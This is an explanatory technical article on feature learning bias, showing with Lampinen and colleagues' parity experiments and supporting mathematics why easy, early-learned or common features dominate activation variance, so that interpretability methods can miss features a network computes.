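# Feature Learning Bias: Why Interpretations of Activations Can Miss Features a Model Computes

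## Reading a network's features from its activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Feature learning bias is a mismatch between how strongly a property of the input shows up in those numbers and its role in the network's computation. A network can compute two properties with equal accuracy and use both in the same way, while one accounts for ten times as much of the variation in a layer's numbers as the other. Researchers who look for large patterns in the numbers may then find the first property and miss the second. This is a problem for interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs, especially when researchers want to establish what a network does not compute as well as what it does.

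### Terms and tools

The numbers a layer produces for an input are its activations, and together they form the layer's representation of that input. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes, such as whether a word is plural or whether a picture shows something red. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as the value f(x) that results from applying some function f to the input x. This definition does not specify where or how the network stores that value.

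Definitions of "feature" vary. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a geometric structure in the activations, such as a direction, that predicts a concept and affects what the network does. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and thought it unwise to commit to any of them too early. The input-based definition suits this report better because, if features were by definition structures in the activations, it would be awkward to ask which of the things a network computes are only weakly represented in them.

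A feature's computational role is what the network does with the feature's value after computing it. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of a network with one output for whether a sentence contains the word "cake" and another for whether the sentence is grammatical. Spotting a word is much easier than judging grammar, but each value goes straight to an output, so the two features play the same role. Representation bias is a difference in how much of the activations' variation two features explain when the network computes them equally well and uses them in the same way.

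Inspecting a layer's units, or neurons, one at a time seldom reveals a language model's features, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, the idea that a layer can hold more features than it has neurons if each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. Features stored this way interfere with each other to some extent. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, but it has shaped the methods researchers use.

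- A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train, on labelled examples, to predict a chosen feature from the activations.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most and ranks them by how much variation each one captures.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is a latent, and the latents with their directions make up a dictionary. A latent may or may not match a feature of the network.

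A probe can only detect features that somebody has already thought to look for. PCA and sparse autoencoders can find unexpected ones, so researchers hoping for a complete list of features, or feature enumeration, have relied mainly on methods of that sort. Elhage and colleagues wanted such a list as grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and because it might expose dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. A list that omits features because they are faint would be least reliable for confirming that something is absent.

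### Lampinen's claim

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind and first author of the 2024 paper, summarized the worry in an online comment on a post that doubted whether activations alone can reveal the features a model uses. Lampinen wrote that activation patterns can be strongly biased towards easy (linear) features over difficult (nonlinear) ones, prevalent features over less prevalent ones, and features learned earlier over those learned later. Interpretations based on activations can therefore miss some important features the model computes.

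Interpretations of activations can miss features partly because a network may represent some features with much less variance than others. Experimenters can check this by training networks on features of known difficulty. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a small network that learned one easy feature and the parity of four bits (whether an odd number of them are 1). The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the parity only around 5%. This difference is a problem only for methods that favour large signals, but Lampinen and colleagues observe that a wide range of analyses treat variance as a proxy for importance. There is some reason to do this, because much of what varies in a layer is noise with no effect on the output, and an analyst who ignored size would have to sort through all of it.

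### Variance explained

The percentages above come from a regression. Write φ(x) for a layer's activations on input x, after subtracting their average over all inputs, and f(x) for the value of the feature, centred in the same way. The regression finds the matrix W that best predicts the activations from the feature's value alone. The variance explained by the feature is then

R² = 1 − E‖Wf(x) − φ(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²

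where E stands for an average over inputs. The denominator is the total variation in the layer, and the numerator is the variation left over once the feature's value is known. Lampinen and colleagues fit W on one set of inputs and calculate R² on another, so a feature with no real influence on the layer can score slightly below zero. They also built their datasets so that the features were statistically independent. With correlated features, the measure could credit the same variation to both.

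A probe runs in the opposite direction. It predicts the feature from the activations, whereas variance explained measures how well the feature predicts the activations, and a feature can do very well on the one measure and badly on the other. Take two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and suppose that the layer holds them along perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ of length 1:

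φ(x) = a₁f₁(x)u₁ + a₂f₂(x)u₂ + r(x)

Here r(x) is everything else in the layer, unrelated to either feature, and the total variance is 1. The best prediction of φ from f₁ alone is a₁f₁u₁, which leaves an average squared error of 1 − a₁². So f₁ explains a₁² of the variance, and f₂ explains a₂². Shares of 50% and 5% mean amplitudes of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and √0.05 ≈ 0.22, so a tenfold gap in variance is only about a threefold gap in amplitude. We can read f₂ by projecting the activations onto u₂. If r does not vary along that direction, the result is always +0.22 or −0.22, and its sign gives the value of f₂. The same is true of f₁, with 0.71 in place of 0.22, so a linear probe would score 100% on both features.

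The proviso about r matters. Suppose that r is Gaussian noise with a total variance of 0.45, spread evenly over 45 perpendicular directions that include u₁ and u₂. The noise in each direction then has a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign along u₂ is wrong for about 1.3% of inputs, while the sign along u₁ is wrong for fewer than one in a trillion, because noise affects a faint feature more than a strong one. By the same reasoning, a network that outputs f₂ correctly on nearly every test input cannot have that much noise along the direction its output layer reads.

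How well a reading along u₂ recovers f₂ also depends on whether the direction of f₁ is perpendicular to u₂. If the direction of f₁ is instead at 60 degrees to u₂, and there is no noise, the shares of variance stay at 50% and 5% because the features are independent. But f₁ now adds or subtracts 0.35 in any reading along u₂, more than the 0.22 that f₂ contributes, so the reading has the wrong sign whenever the two features have opposite signs, which happens on half of all inputs. A probe that reads along the direction perpendicular to f₁'s gets ±0.19 and makes no errors. *stefanhex's shortform*, a forum post, uses the example of true and false statements to make the general point that when something else varies along a direction that is not perpendicular to the feature's, the best direction for a probe differs from the feature's direction.

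A feature's prevalence affects how much it contributes to the variance of the activations. If a feature is present in a fraction p of the inputs and its presence shifts the activations by a distance d, it contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. A feature present in half the inputs therefore contributes 0.25d², while one present in a tenth of them contributes 0.09d², even if both shift the activations by the same distance.

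### Three ways to miss a feature

An analysis of activations can fail to turn up an expected feature for quite different reasons, and only one of them is representation bias.

An analysis may fail to find a feature because the network never learned it, in which case the analysis is correct and a better method would not find the feature either. Networks often fail to learn a feature when another feature predicts the same label, since either one is enough. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers came to depend on colour when several features competed to predict a label, and other work in which classifiers relied on texture more than on shape. Researchers can check for this by testing the network on inputs where the two features predict different labels. In their own experiments, Lampinen and colleagues removed the competition by giving every feature its own output.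 With a few exceptions that they note, their networks scored above 95% on every feature on inputs held out from training.

Alternatively, the network has learned the feature but represents it weakly, like f₂ above. The network performs the task well, and a probe trained with the right labels finds the feature easily, but a method that starts from the largest patterns finds it late or not at all. Lampinen's comment describes this case. Lampinen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such features may be difficult to detect without knowing beforehand what the system represents. They fear a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that give strong signals and neglects others that matter to behaviour.

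A tool can also miss a feature that is plain in the activations. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption in sparse autoencoders, in which a latent for a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a latent for a more specific feature has absorbed its direction. They also report that simple probes have outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which are trained on labels while the autoencoders are not. Still, a linear classifier could only do so well if the information was in the activations, so the shortfall in these cases comes from the autoencoder.

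Any of these explanations could account for a feature missing from a list. Attributing the gap to representation bias requires showing that the network computes the feature, and that the feature accounts for a small share of the variance compared with features the same tool recovers.

The opposite mistake is to infer that a model uses a feature just because a probe can detect it. High probe accuracy shows that a layer contains information about the feature, but Barez and colleagues warn that this information may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in later computation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), another survey, makes a similar distinction using sentiment. A latent may predict a text's sentiment, allow researchers to steer the sentiment of the model's output, or carry the model's own estimate of sentiment, and evidence for one of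 these is not evidence for the others.

### Two senses of "nonlinear"

A feature is "easy" if it is a linear function of the input, such as the value of a single bit, and "hard" if computing it takes nonlinear steps. The smallest example of a hard feature is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two bits x and y is 1. No linear classifier can compute XOR. It would need weights a and b and a constant c for which ax + by + c is positive when XOR is true and negative when it is false. The two true cases require a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, which add up to a + b + 2c > 0. The two false cases require c < 0 and a + b + c < 0, which add up to a + b + 2c < 0, a contradiction.

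XOR is not a linear function of its two input bits, but a network can compute it using an intermediate layer. If one unit in that layer computes OR (at least one bit is 1) and another computes AND (both bits are 1), then XOR equals OR minus AND, which is a linear function of the layer's activations. Calling a feature nonlinear can therefore mean either that it is hard to compute from the input or that a linear probe cannot read it at the layer under study. Elhage and colleagues distinguish the two. They hold that the features networks represent are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear.

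Hard features are often linearly readable late in a network. In the small network that computes parity, this is guaranteed because the output layer is itself a linear classifier. If the network gives the right answer, the layer just before the output must hold the parity in a form that a linear classifier can read. A linear probe on that layer can therefore succeed even though the same probe on the raw input would fail. A feature with a 5% share is faint, but the small share is not evidence of a complicated encoding, and replacing linear probes with more powerful ones would not make the feature stronger.

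Features are not always linearly readable, however. At an early layer, the network may not have finished computing a feature, and Barez and colleagues list several studies of representations that a linear description does not fit well. Lampinen and colleagues give an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which is a family of techniques for calculating with encrypted data. Each step produces a new encrypted result that decrypts to the correct intermediate value, but a linear probe could not read any of these values from the encrypted data. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar computational demands may push learning systems towards simpler formats.

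A more flexible probe may succeed where a linear probe fails, but Barez and colleagues advise caution about any such success, because a flexible probe may compute the feature itself instead of finding it in the layer. Even a probe with one hidden layer can learn to compute XOR perfectly from the two raw bits, before any other network has processed them.

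## An easy and a hard feature in the same network

The main evidence for representation bias is an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues. They trained a small network to output two features of a string of bits, one easy and one hard. Because they had defined both features, they could check that the network computed each one and compare how much of the network's activity each feature accounted for.

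### The network and its two tasks

The easy feature is the value of a single input bit, A. The hard feature is the parity of four other bits, or their sum modulo 2:

f_easy = A

f_hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The remaining bits are random, and the network has to learn to ignore them. (The inputs are 32 bits long according to the paper's main text, but 64 according to its appendix.) Each feature equals 1 in half of the data, and the two features are statistically independent.

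Eight of the 16 possible patterns of four bits have an odd number of 1s, so someone who knows none of the bits has an even chance of guessing the parity. Knowing three of them doesn't improve that chance. A network therefore cannot learn the parity one relevant bit at a time, whereas a single weight is enough to read off A. Lampinen and colleagues note that the parity takes a larger network to compute than A does, more updates to learn, and more examples before the network gets new inputs right.

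In the main runs, they copied the easy bit into four input positions so that both features used the same number of inputs. The pattern was the same when they repeated the experiment with a single copy, which makes a weaker signal, though the gap between the features was slightly smaller.

The network is a multilayer perceptron, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. It has four hidden layers, of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and two outputs, one for each feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained it on 4,096 examples and repeated the training from ten different sets of random starting weights. Even with the shorter inputs and the copied bit, possible inputs outnumber training examples by more than 100,000 to one, so a network that only memorized its examples would do badly on new ones.

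### Why each feature has its own output

Lampinen and colleagues took their measurements at the last hidden layer. If φ is the list of 64 activations there, each output computes

z = w · φ + b

with its own weights w and constant b, and the network's answer for that feature is 1 when z is positive. Training penalizes mistakes on the two outputs in the same way, so the two features have the same computational role, and neither can stand in for the other. A network that had learned only A would still be guessing at the parity, and its error on that output would stay high until it learned the parity too.

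Most earlier experiments on simple and complex features lacked this property, because the features competed to predict a single label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, gave networks inputs that contained an easy feature and a hard one. They made the hard feature match the label 90% of the time and varied how often the easy one did. The networks preferred the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half identified the correct class. They then shuffled one half at a time among the images. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference.

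The feature that loses such a competition may be absent rather than faint. Hermann and Lampinen could reliably decode their hard feature only from networks that relied on it. The outcome of a competition also varies. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict that networks will move from simple shortcuts to complex features as training data increases, but only once the gain in prediction justifies the more complicated rule. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different method to analyze the digits and photographs of Shah and colleagues, and finds that networks generally do learn features from the photographs.

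Hermann and Lampinen had also trained one network to report the easy and the hard feature through separate outputs. They found that its activations closely resembled those of a network that used only the easy feature. This result was the starting point for the 2024 experiment, which measured each feature's share directly.

### Equal accuracy, unequal shares

The trained networks made no mistakes on held-out inputs for either feature. They learned the easy feature almost at once. Even before training, a linear probe could read it from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, because random weights preserve much of the information about individual input bits. The parity took much longer to learn. By the end of training, the loss was approaching zero for both outputs, so the networks had learned the two features similarly well. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance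 in the last hidden layer, while the parity explained about 5%.

Surprisingly, the variance due to the easy feature also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while accuracy on the parity was improving fastest. Lampinen and colleagues plotted each feature's variance as a fraction of the total at the end of training, so the rise in this curve is a real increase in variance and not just a larger share of a shrinking total. Learning the hard feature added some variance of its own but also made the easy feature more dominant, which they suggest was due to some "cooperative" pressure.

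The output layer doesn't require such a gap. Suppose we stretched the activations along the parity's direction by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and shrank the weight that reads this direction by the same factor. If only the parity varies along that direction, every output would stay the same, while the parity's variance would rise tenfold to match the easy feature's. The total variance would rise from 1 to 1.45, and each feature would explain about 34% of it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyzes this kind of freedom mathematically in two-layer linear networks. It shows that two networks can compute the same function with dissimilar representations, and that networks with similar representations can compute different functions. It also shows that a network can perform well on new data without adopting a representation specific to its task. Requiring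 robustness to noise in the network's weights does restrict which representations it can use.

A little under half of the variance belongs to neither feature. As Lampinen and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 paper, two outputs can depend on at most two of the layer's 64 dimensions, so activity in the other 62 has no effect on the answers. The features' own variance can also lie partly in those 62 dimensions. If the easy feature shifts the activations partly along directions that affect neither output, that part of the shift adds to the feature's share of the variance without helping the network to report it.

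### Single units and sparsity

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the measurement for each of the 64 units in one of the trained networks. Most units responded to the easy feature. The units that carried the most information about the parity usually carried even more about the easy feature, and they tended to be the ones that had responded most strongly to the easy feature early in training. As the network learned the parity, some of these units began to carry information about it, while their response to the easy feature also grew. A few units instead became somewhat more specialized in the parity. These had started with at least as much information about the parity's input bits as about A.

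Few units could therefore serve as a clean "parity unit". A researcher who labelled each unit by the feature that best predicts its activity would label most of the parity-carrying units as easy-feature units. The 2025 paper raises a similar concern about neuroscience, where an analysis might group cells that carry both signals with cells that carry only the easy one, or discard them for responding to more than one thing.

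The network also represented harder features more sparsely, meaning that it concentrated them in fewer units. To measure this, Lampinen and colleagues first rescaled every unit to have the same variance, and then trained a linear probe to predict the feature. They converted the sizes of the probe's weights into positive shares p₁, …, p₆₄ that add up to 1, and calculated

sparsity = 1 − H(p) / ln 64

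where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the shares. A probe that relies on all 64 units equally scores 0, one that relies on a single unit scores 1, and one that splits its reliance evenly among 16 units scores a third. The harder features had higher scores, even in networks that had learned them first. Sparsity here means that few units carry a feature, whereas in a sparse autoencoder it means that few latents are active on any one input.

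The sparsity result is less certain than the variance result. A softmax converts the weights to shares, so scaling up all the weights by the same factor makes the shares more uneven. A probe may need larger weights to detect a feature that explains little variance, which would raise its sparsity score even if its relative weights on the units stayed the same. The difference in variance could therefore account for some of the difference in sparsity.

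### More than two features

A language model computes far more than two features, so Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on 128 datasets to output four features at once, drawn at random from a set of five of varying difficulty. Simpler features generally explained more of the variance than more complex ones. A feature's share of the variance also depended on which other features the network had to learn. Adding linear features reduced the shares of the others, while adding hard features increased the shares of simpler ones. Features of medium difficulty, such as XOR, tended to increase the shares of simpler features and reduce those of equally hard or harder ones.

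Some reduction is unavoidable because the shares of independent features cannot add up to more than 100%. The increase is more informative because it repeats the pattern from the two-feature network, where learning the parity enlarged the easy feature's variance. With the small training sets in this experiment, the networks generalized the hardest feature reliably only when the other three were all linear, so its low share in the other combinations may partly reflect a failure to learn it. The two-feature experiment avoids this ambiguity.

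### Changing one answer and not the other

Variance explained, like a probe's accuracy, does not show that the network uses the pattern. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Lampinen and colleagues therefore checked, in one of their networks, whether the patterns they had measured affected the outputs.

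For each feature, they subtracted the activations that the regression predicts when the feature is absent from those it predicts when the feature is present. For a feature with only two values, these predictions are the average activations in the two cases. They then added a positive or negative multiple of the resulting difference vector, d, to the activations on each test input and checked how the network's answers changed. Moving the activations along the easy feature's difference vector flipped the network's answer about that feature on every input and changed none of its answers about the parity. Moving them along the parity's difference vector flipped the parity answers and left the answers about the easy feature unchanged, unless the move was extremely large.

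At the last hidden layer, part of this outcome follows from arithmetic. Adding c times d_easy to the activations changes the easy output's z by c(w_easy · d_easy). Since z is a weighted sum of the activations, w_easy · d_easy is the average z when A is 1 minus the average z when A is 0. If the network always gets A right, z is positive when A is 1 and negative when A is 0, so this difference is positive and a large enough push flips every answer. The same push changes the parity output's z by c(w_hard · d_easy), where w_hard · d_easy is the average difference A makes to that z. The parity is independent of A, so this difference will be close to zero if the network outputs the parity with equal confidence whatever A is. Unless it is exactly zero, a large enough push will also disturb the parity answer.

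Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the consequences of variance they demonstrate are mathematically necessary, and that they include them for clarity. The intervention does establish that the network's answers depend on the 5% of variance they attribute to the parity. It would be a more demanding test at an earlier layer, where several nonlinear steps lie between the intervention and the output. It also cannot rule out other routes from a feature to the output, since a strong intervention may override other signals that would normally contribute.

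The hard feature, parity, needed the smaller push because the activations for odd and even parity lie close together. In the simplified layer described earlier, the easy feature has an amplitude of 0.71 and parity has an amplitude of 0.22. The average activations for the two values of a feature lie one amplitude on either side of the middle, so the difference vectors have lengths of about 1.41 and 0.45. If the network's decision boundary lies halfway between the two averages, a push of half the difference vector flips the answer. That is a push of 0.71 for the easy feature and 0.22 for parity.

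A disturbance of a given size is therefore more likely to disrupt the hard feature than the easy one, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the two may differ in robustness for this reason. For the same reason, variance is a poor guide to how much a change in the activations will affect behaviour. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about larger models. It describes tests on concept vectors, which are directions derived from a model's activations on prompts about particular concepts. A component that accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of these vectors' variance had the larger effect on the task. The survey warns against generalizing the exact figures but concludes that researchers need to measure variance and behavioural effect separately.

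The intervention also separated two features that the individual units had mixed together. Switching off a unit that carries both features could disturb both answers, whereas a push along a well-chosen direction changes only one. Similarly, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that intervening on different subspaces (sets of directions) in language models can disrupt the processing of syntax and of meaning separately, even though the same units take part in both.

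### Later work and limits

The 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues, which gives the figures of 50% and 5%, describes the same experiment, not a second measurement. They have published a short program that reproduces the basic result. Bakhtiari (2024) reports an independent test of one of its consequences in an online post. Lampinen and colleagues had trained new classifiers on the activations of their trained networks to predict a label that the easy and hard features indicated equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Bakhtiari found the same, then tested a classifier on data in which both features predicted the label poorly. The classifier's answers shifted towards the answer associated with the absence of the easy feature. This supports the claim that unequal shares affect later learning, but Bakhtiari did not measure the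 shares again.

In their 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues specified the features, made them independent and confirmed that the network computed both, so they could tell a weak representation from a missing one. No one can do this for a full-sized language model, whose features are unknown, numerous and correlated with each other. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their data were synthetic and their networks small, and that larger networks might have qualitatively different biases. They cite a study of image classifiers by Fel and colleagues (2024) as compatible evidence from more realistic training, though with less control over the features.

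The experiments also covered only classification, in which each output is one of a few discrete options. A network that had to predict a continuous quantity might distribute its variance differently. The features in these tasks also keep a fixed meaning, whereas a language model can reorganize what it represents depending on context.

The comparison also requires the network to learn the hard feature, and architectures differ in how well they do this. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained multilayer perceptrons and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on parities of various lengths. The transformers handled noisy labels better but had trouble with the more complex parities, even with large amounts of data, while the perceptrons improved steadily as the data increased. The models also differed in size and training settings, and Paren measured accuracy, not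 variance. Still, transformers might not learn a hard parity if someone extends the 2024 experiment to them.

One could also object to the word "bias", since the parity takes more computation than a single bit and the network perhaps has good reason to represent it differently. Lampinen and colleagues grant that a feature's complexity could be counted as part of its computational role. But they reply in the 2025 paper that the difference, whatever we call it, biases the conclusions people reach with common methods of analysis. That reply is enough for interpretability, where the concern is whether researchers will find the feature.

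The last limitation is that linear regression measures only how a feature changes the average activations, but a feature can also affect activations without changing their average. For example, a unit's activation might be +1 when the parity equals some irrelevant random bit N, and −1 when it does not. The unit averages zero whether the parity is odd or even, so the parity explains none of its variance. But anyone who knows N can work out the parity exactly from the unit's activation. If the network held much of its information about the parity in mixtures like this, the figure of 5% would be too low. Such mixtures could not have produced the network's answers directly, because the output layer decodes the parity linearly.

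The regression also misses intermediate steps. A natural way to compute the parity is to first count how many of the four bits are 1, and parity alone does not fully predict the activity of a unit that tracks this count. Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by fitting a second regression on all 16 patterns of the four bits, which captures any function of those bits. A large gap remained in networks that had learned both features at the same time.

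## Why easy, early and common features dominate

The output layer does not require the tenfold gap between the easy feature and the parity, so the gap needs another explanation. The two features differ in at least two ways that could matter. Networks learn the easy feature much sooner, and they can encode the parity in more ways than they can encode a single bit. Lampinen and colleagues tested the first explanation on their small networks by changing the order of training, and the second by changing what they measured.

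### Training the hard feature first

Some networks trained on both features from the start, while others trained on either the easy feature or the hard one (parity) until they had fully learned it, and then on both. Starting with the easy feature made almost no difference, because networks learn it first anyway. Starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap in variance explained. The hard feature explained more variance than the easy one at the end of the first stage, but the easy feature quickly overtook it once the networks began to learn both, and still explained more at the end of training.

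The measurement changed to a regression on all 16 patterns of the four bits, which captures intermediate steps as well as the parity. Lampinen and colleagues ran such regressions for a range of hard features, the simplest of which was an AND of several bits.

| Training | Hard feature measured by its value | Hard feature measured by all its input patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Large gap in favour of the easy feature | Gap still large |
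| Hard feature first | Smaller gap | No gap, and sometimes a slight bias towards the hard feature |

Neither change alone closes the gap. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) concluded that the two factors together explain most of the bias.

However, the pattern regression can overstate the hard feature's share of the activity, because it counts all activity related to the feature's four bits, whether or not the network uses it to compute the parity. Before any training, the parity explains less variance than the easy feature, but the 16 patterns explain more, even though the network has not yet learned the parity. The closed gap therefore means that activity related to the hard feature's inputs can be as large as activity related to the easy feature, and some of it may be left over from the input.

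### Two ways to compute XOR

Exclusive or (XOR) shows why a hard feature's value can leave much of the activity that computes it unexplained. A network can compute the XOR of two bits, X and Y, as "at least one bit is 1, and not both" or as "X is 1 and Y is 0, or Y is 1 and X is 0". Each method needs two hidden units, but the units in one method respond differently to the four possible inputs than the units in the other.

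| X, Y | XOR | OR | NOT AND | X and not Y | Y and not X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the OR and NOT AND units, the inputs 0,1 and 1,0 produce identical activity, so the network loses the information about which bit was 1. With the other pair of units, the inputs 0,0 and 1,1 become indistinguishable. Each code loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no function, linear or not, can convert either code into the other.

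The value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in either code. If the four inputs are equally likely, each unit has a variance of 3/16, so the pair has 3/8. Changing XOR from 0 to 1 shifts each unit's average activity by ½, which contributes ¼ × (¼ + ¼) = 1/8 by the formula p(1 − p)d². The other two thirds come from differences between inputs with the same XOR value. A regression on all four input patterns would explain all of the variance.

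A single bit cannot lose variance in this way, because activity that depends only on A takes one value when A is 0 and another when A is 1, and a straight line fits any two points exactly. More generally, Lampinen and colleagues consider a feature's natural codes, which are those that could occur in the smallest two-layer network that computes it. They say that all the natural codes for a linear feature are linear transformations of one another, while a nonlinear feature can have several that are not. They suggest that this difference spreads the nonlinear feature's variance over more dimensions.

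Four bits leave more room for such losses, because activity that depends on them can vary in 15 independent ways, and the parity is only one of these. For example, a unit might count how many of the bits are 1. When the parity is odd, the count is 1 or 3, equally often, and averages 2. When the parity is even, the count is 0, 2 or 4, in the ratio 1:6:1, and also averages 2. The parity therefore explains none of the unit's variance, even though the count determines the parity.

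The two XOR codes are inequivalent by logic alone, but how much trained networks rely on such codes has to be measured, and the pattern regression measures it only indirectly.

### Common and rare features

A feature's frequency in the training data also affects how much of the variance in a network's activations it explains. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to output two single-bit features and two parities. One feature of each type was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. They used 32,768 training examples, eight times as many as in the main experiment, and repeated the training 32 times. The networks output all four features perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty.

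Lampinen and colleagues explain this by learning order, since a common feature in effect gets more updates and the network learns it sooner. But some of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. By the same formula, p(1 − p)d², a rare feature that shifts the activations as far as a common one would explain only 36% as much variance, even if the network had learned both in the same way. Comparing the shifts themselves, or measuring variance on inputs where every feature is present half the time, would separate this effect from that of learning order, but the published comparison does neither. The comparison does show that a method that ranks features by variance will put rare ones lower, which is also a concern for sparse autoencoders.

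### Learning order in a linear network

The best-understood explanation of why networks learn some things before others is for networks without nonlinear units. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) analyzed a network with one hidden layer, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another. Such a network can only compute linear functions, but learning is nonlinear because the two matrices are multiplied together.

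They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The relation between inputs and targets then splits into separate modes, each of which pairs one direction in the input with one direction in the output. The strength s of a mode is the correlation between the two in the training data. Suppose that the network carries a mode with a weight b into the hidden layer and a weight c out of it, so that its own version of the mode has strength a = bc. The squared error for the mode is proportional to (s − bc)², and gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

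τ db/dt = c(s − bc)

τ dc/dt = b(s − bc)

where τ is a time constant set by the learning rate. By the product rule, a changes at the rate

τ da/dt = (b² + c²)(s − a)

If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, so b² = c² = a, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The rate is proportional to a itself. A mode that starts near zero therefore grows very slowly, then quickly, then levels off as a approaches s. Solving the equation gives the time a mode needs to get from a starting strength a₀ to half its final strength:

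t = (τ/2s) ln[(s − a₀)/a₀]

If two modes of strength 1 and 0.1 both start at 0.001, the strong mode reaches half its final strength after ½ ln 999, or about 3.5, time constants, and the weak mode after 5 ln 99, or about 23. After 7 time constants, the strong mode has reached 99.9% of its final strength and the weak one about 4%. The error would therefore drop, plateau for a long time, and then drop again.

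The order depends on having two layers of weights. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) compares this network with one that has a single layer. In the single-layer network, a mode's strength b follows τ db/dt = s − b, so every mode that starts from zero reaches half its final strength s after about 0.7 time constants, however weak it is.

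Frequency enters through s, because the correlation is an average over all training examples. Imagine that each example contains exactly one of several items, and that the network has to report which. An item that appears in a fraction p of the examples contributes to the average only in those examples, so its s equals p. Rare items also have less variance in the input, which breaks the assumption of equal variances, but the equation is easy to adapt:

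τ da/dt = 2pa(1 − a)

Frequency acts here like a learning rate. An item that appears in 10% of the examples takes five times as long to learn as one that appears in 50%, but both reach the same final strength.

These results are exact for linear networks that start from suitably balanced weights. Saxe and colleagues also ran simulations from small random weights and found that the formulas were still a good approximation. They then trained a nonlinear network on the same task and got similar curves, but warned that this similarity probably depends on the problem. It does not hold for parity, for example.

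### Why parity is slow to learn

Write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a 1. The parity of k bits is then their product, χ = x₁x₂…x_k, which is −1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. Now take any function g of the input that ignores at least one of the k bits, say x_k. Since x_k is random and independent of everything else,

E[χg] = E[x_k] · E[x₁…x_{k−1} g] = 0

The parity is therefore uncorrelated with each of its bits and with anything else calculated from fewer than all k. In a linear network this means s = 0, so the learning equation becomes τ da/dt = −2a², and any initial strength of the parity mode shrinks towards zero.

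A network with nonlinear units can learn parity, but it starts with very little to go on. Consider a hidden unit that applies a function σ to the weighted sum w · x. At the start of training, when the outputs are close to neutral, the parity target pushes the weight on input xᵢ by an amount proportional to

E[χ xᵢ σ′(w · x)]

where σ′ is the slope of σ. If σ is linear, the slope is constant and the average is zero. With a rectifier, which passes positive sums and blocks or shrinks negative ones, the slope depends on the sign of a sum over all the inputs. It therefore varies slightly with every combination of bits, and the average is usually small but not zero.

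We can roughly bound the size of the useful part of the gradient. There are 35,960 ways to choose four of the 32 input bits, and the parities of different sets of bits are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of any one function with all these parities sum to at most 1, so a typical correlation is at most about 0.005. In a sample of 4,096 examples, two unrelated quantities have a chance correlation of around 0.016. The useful part of the gradient is therefore likely to be smaller than the sampling noise, whereas the easy bit has a correlation of 1 with its own target.

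Networks do eventually find the relevant bits, and *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) examines how this happens in ordinary training. In Paren's summary, the gradients depend slightly differently on relevant and irrelevant bits, and this difference grows gradually while the loss stays flat, until accuracy rises sharply. The number of steps needed grows roughly as a power of the input length, and the power increases with k, the number of relevant bits. Paren also reviews proofs that any method that learns only from statistical averages over the data needs exponentially many such averages to find a parity in the worst case.

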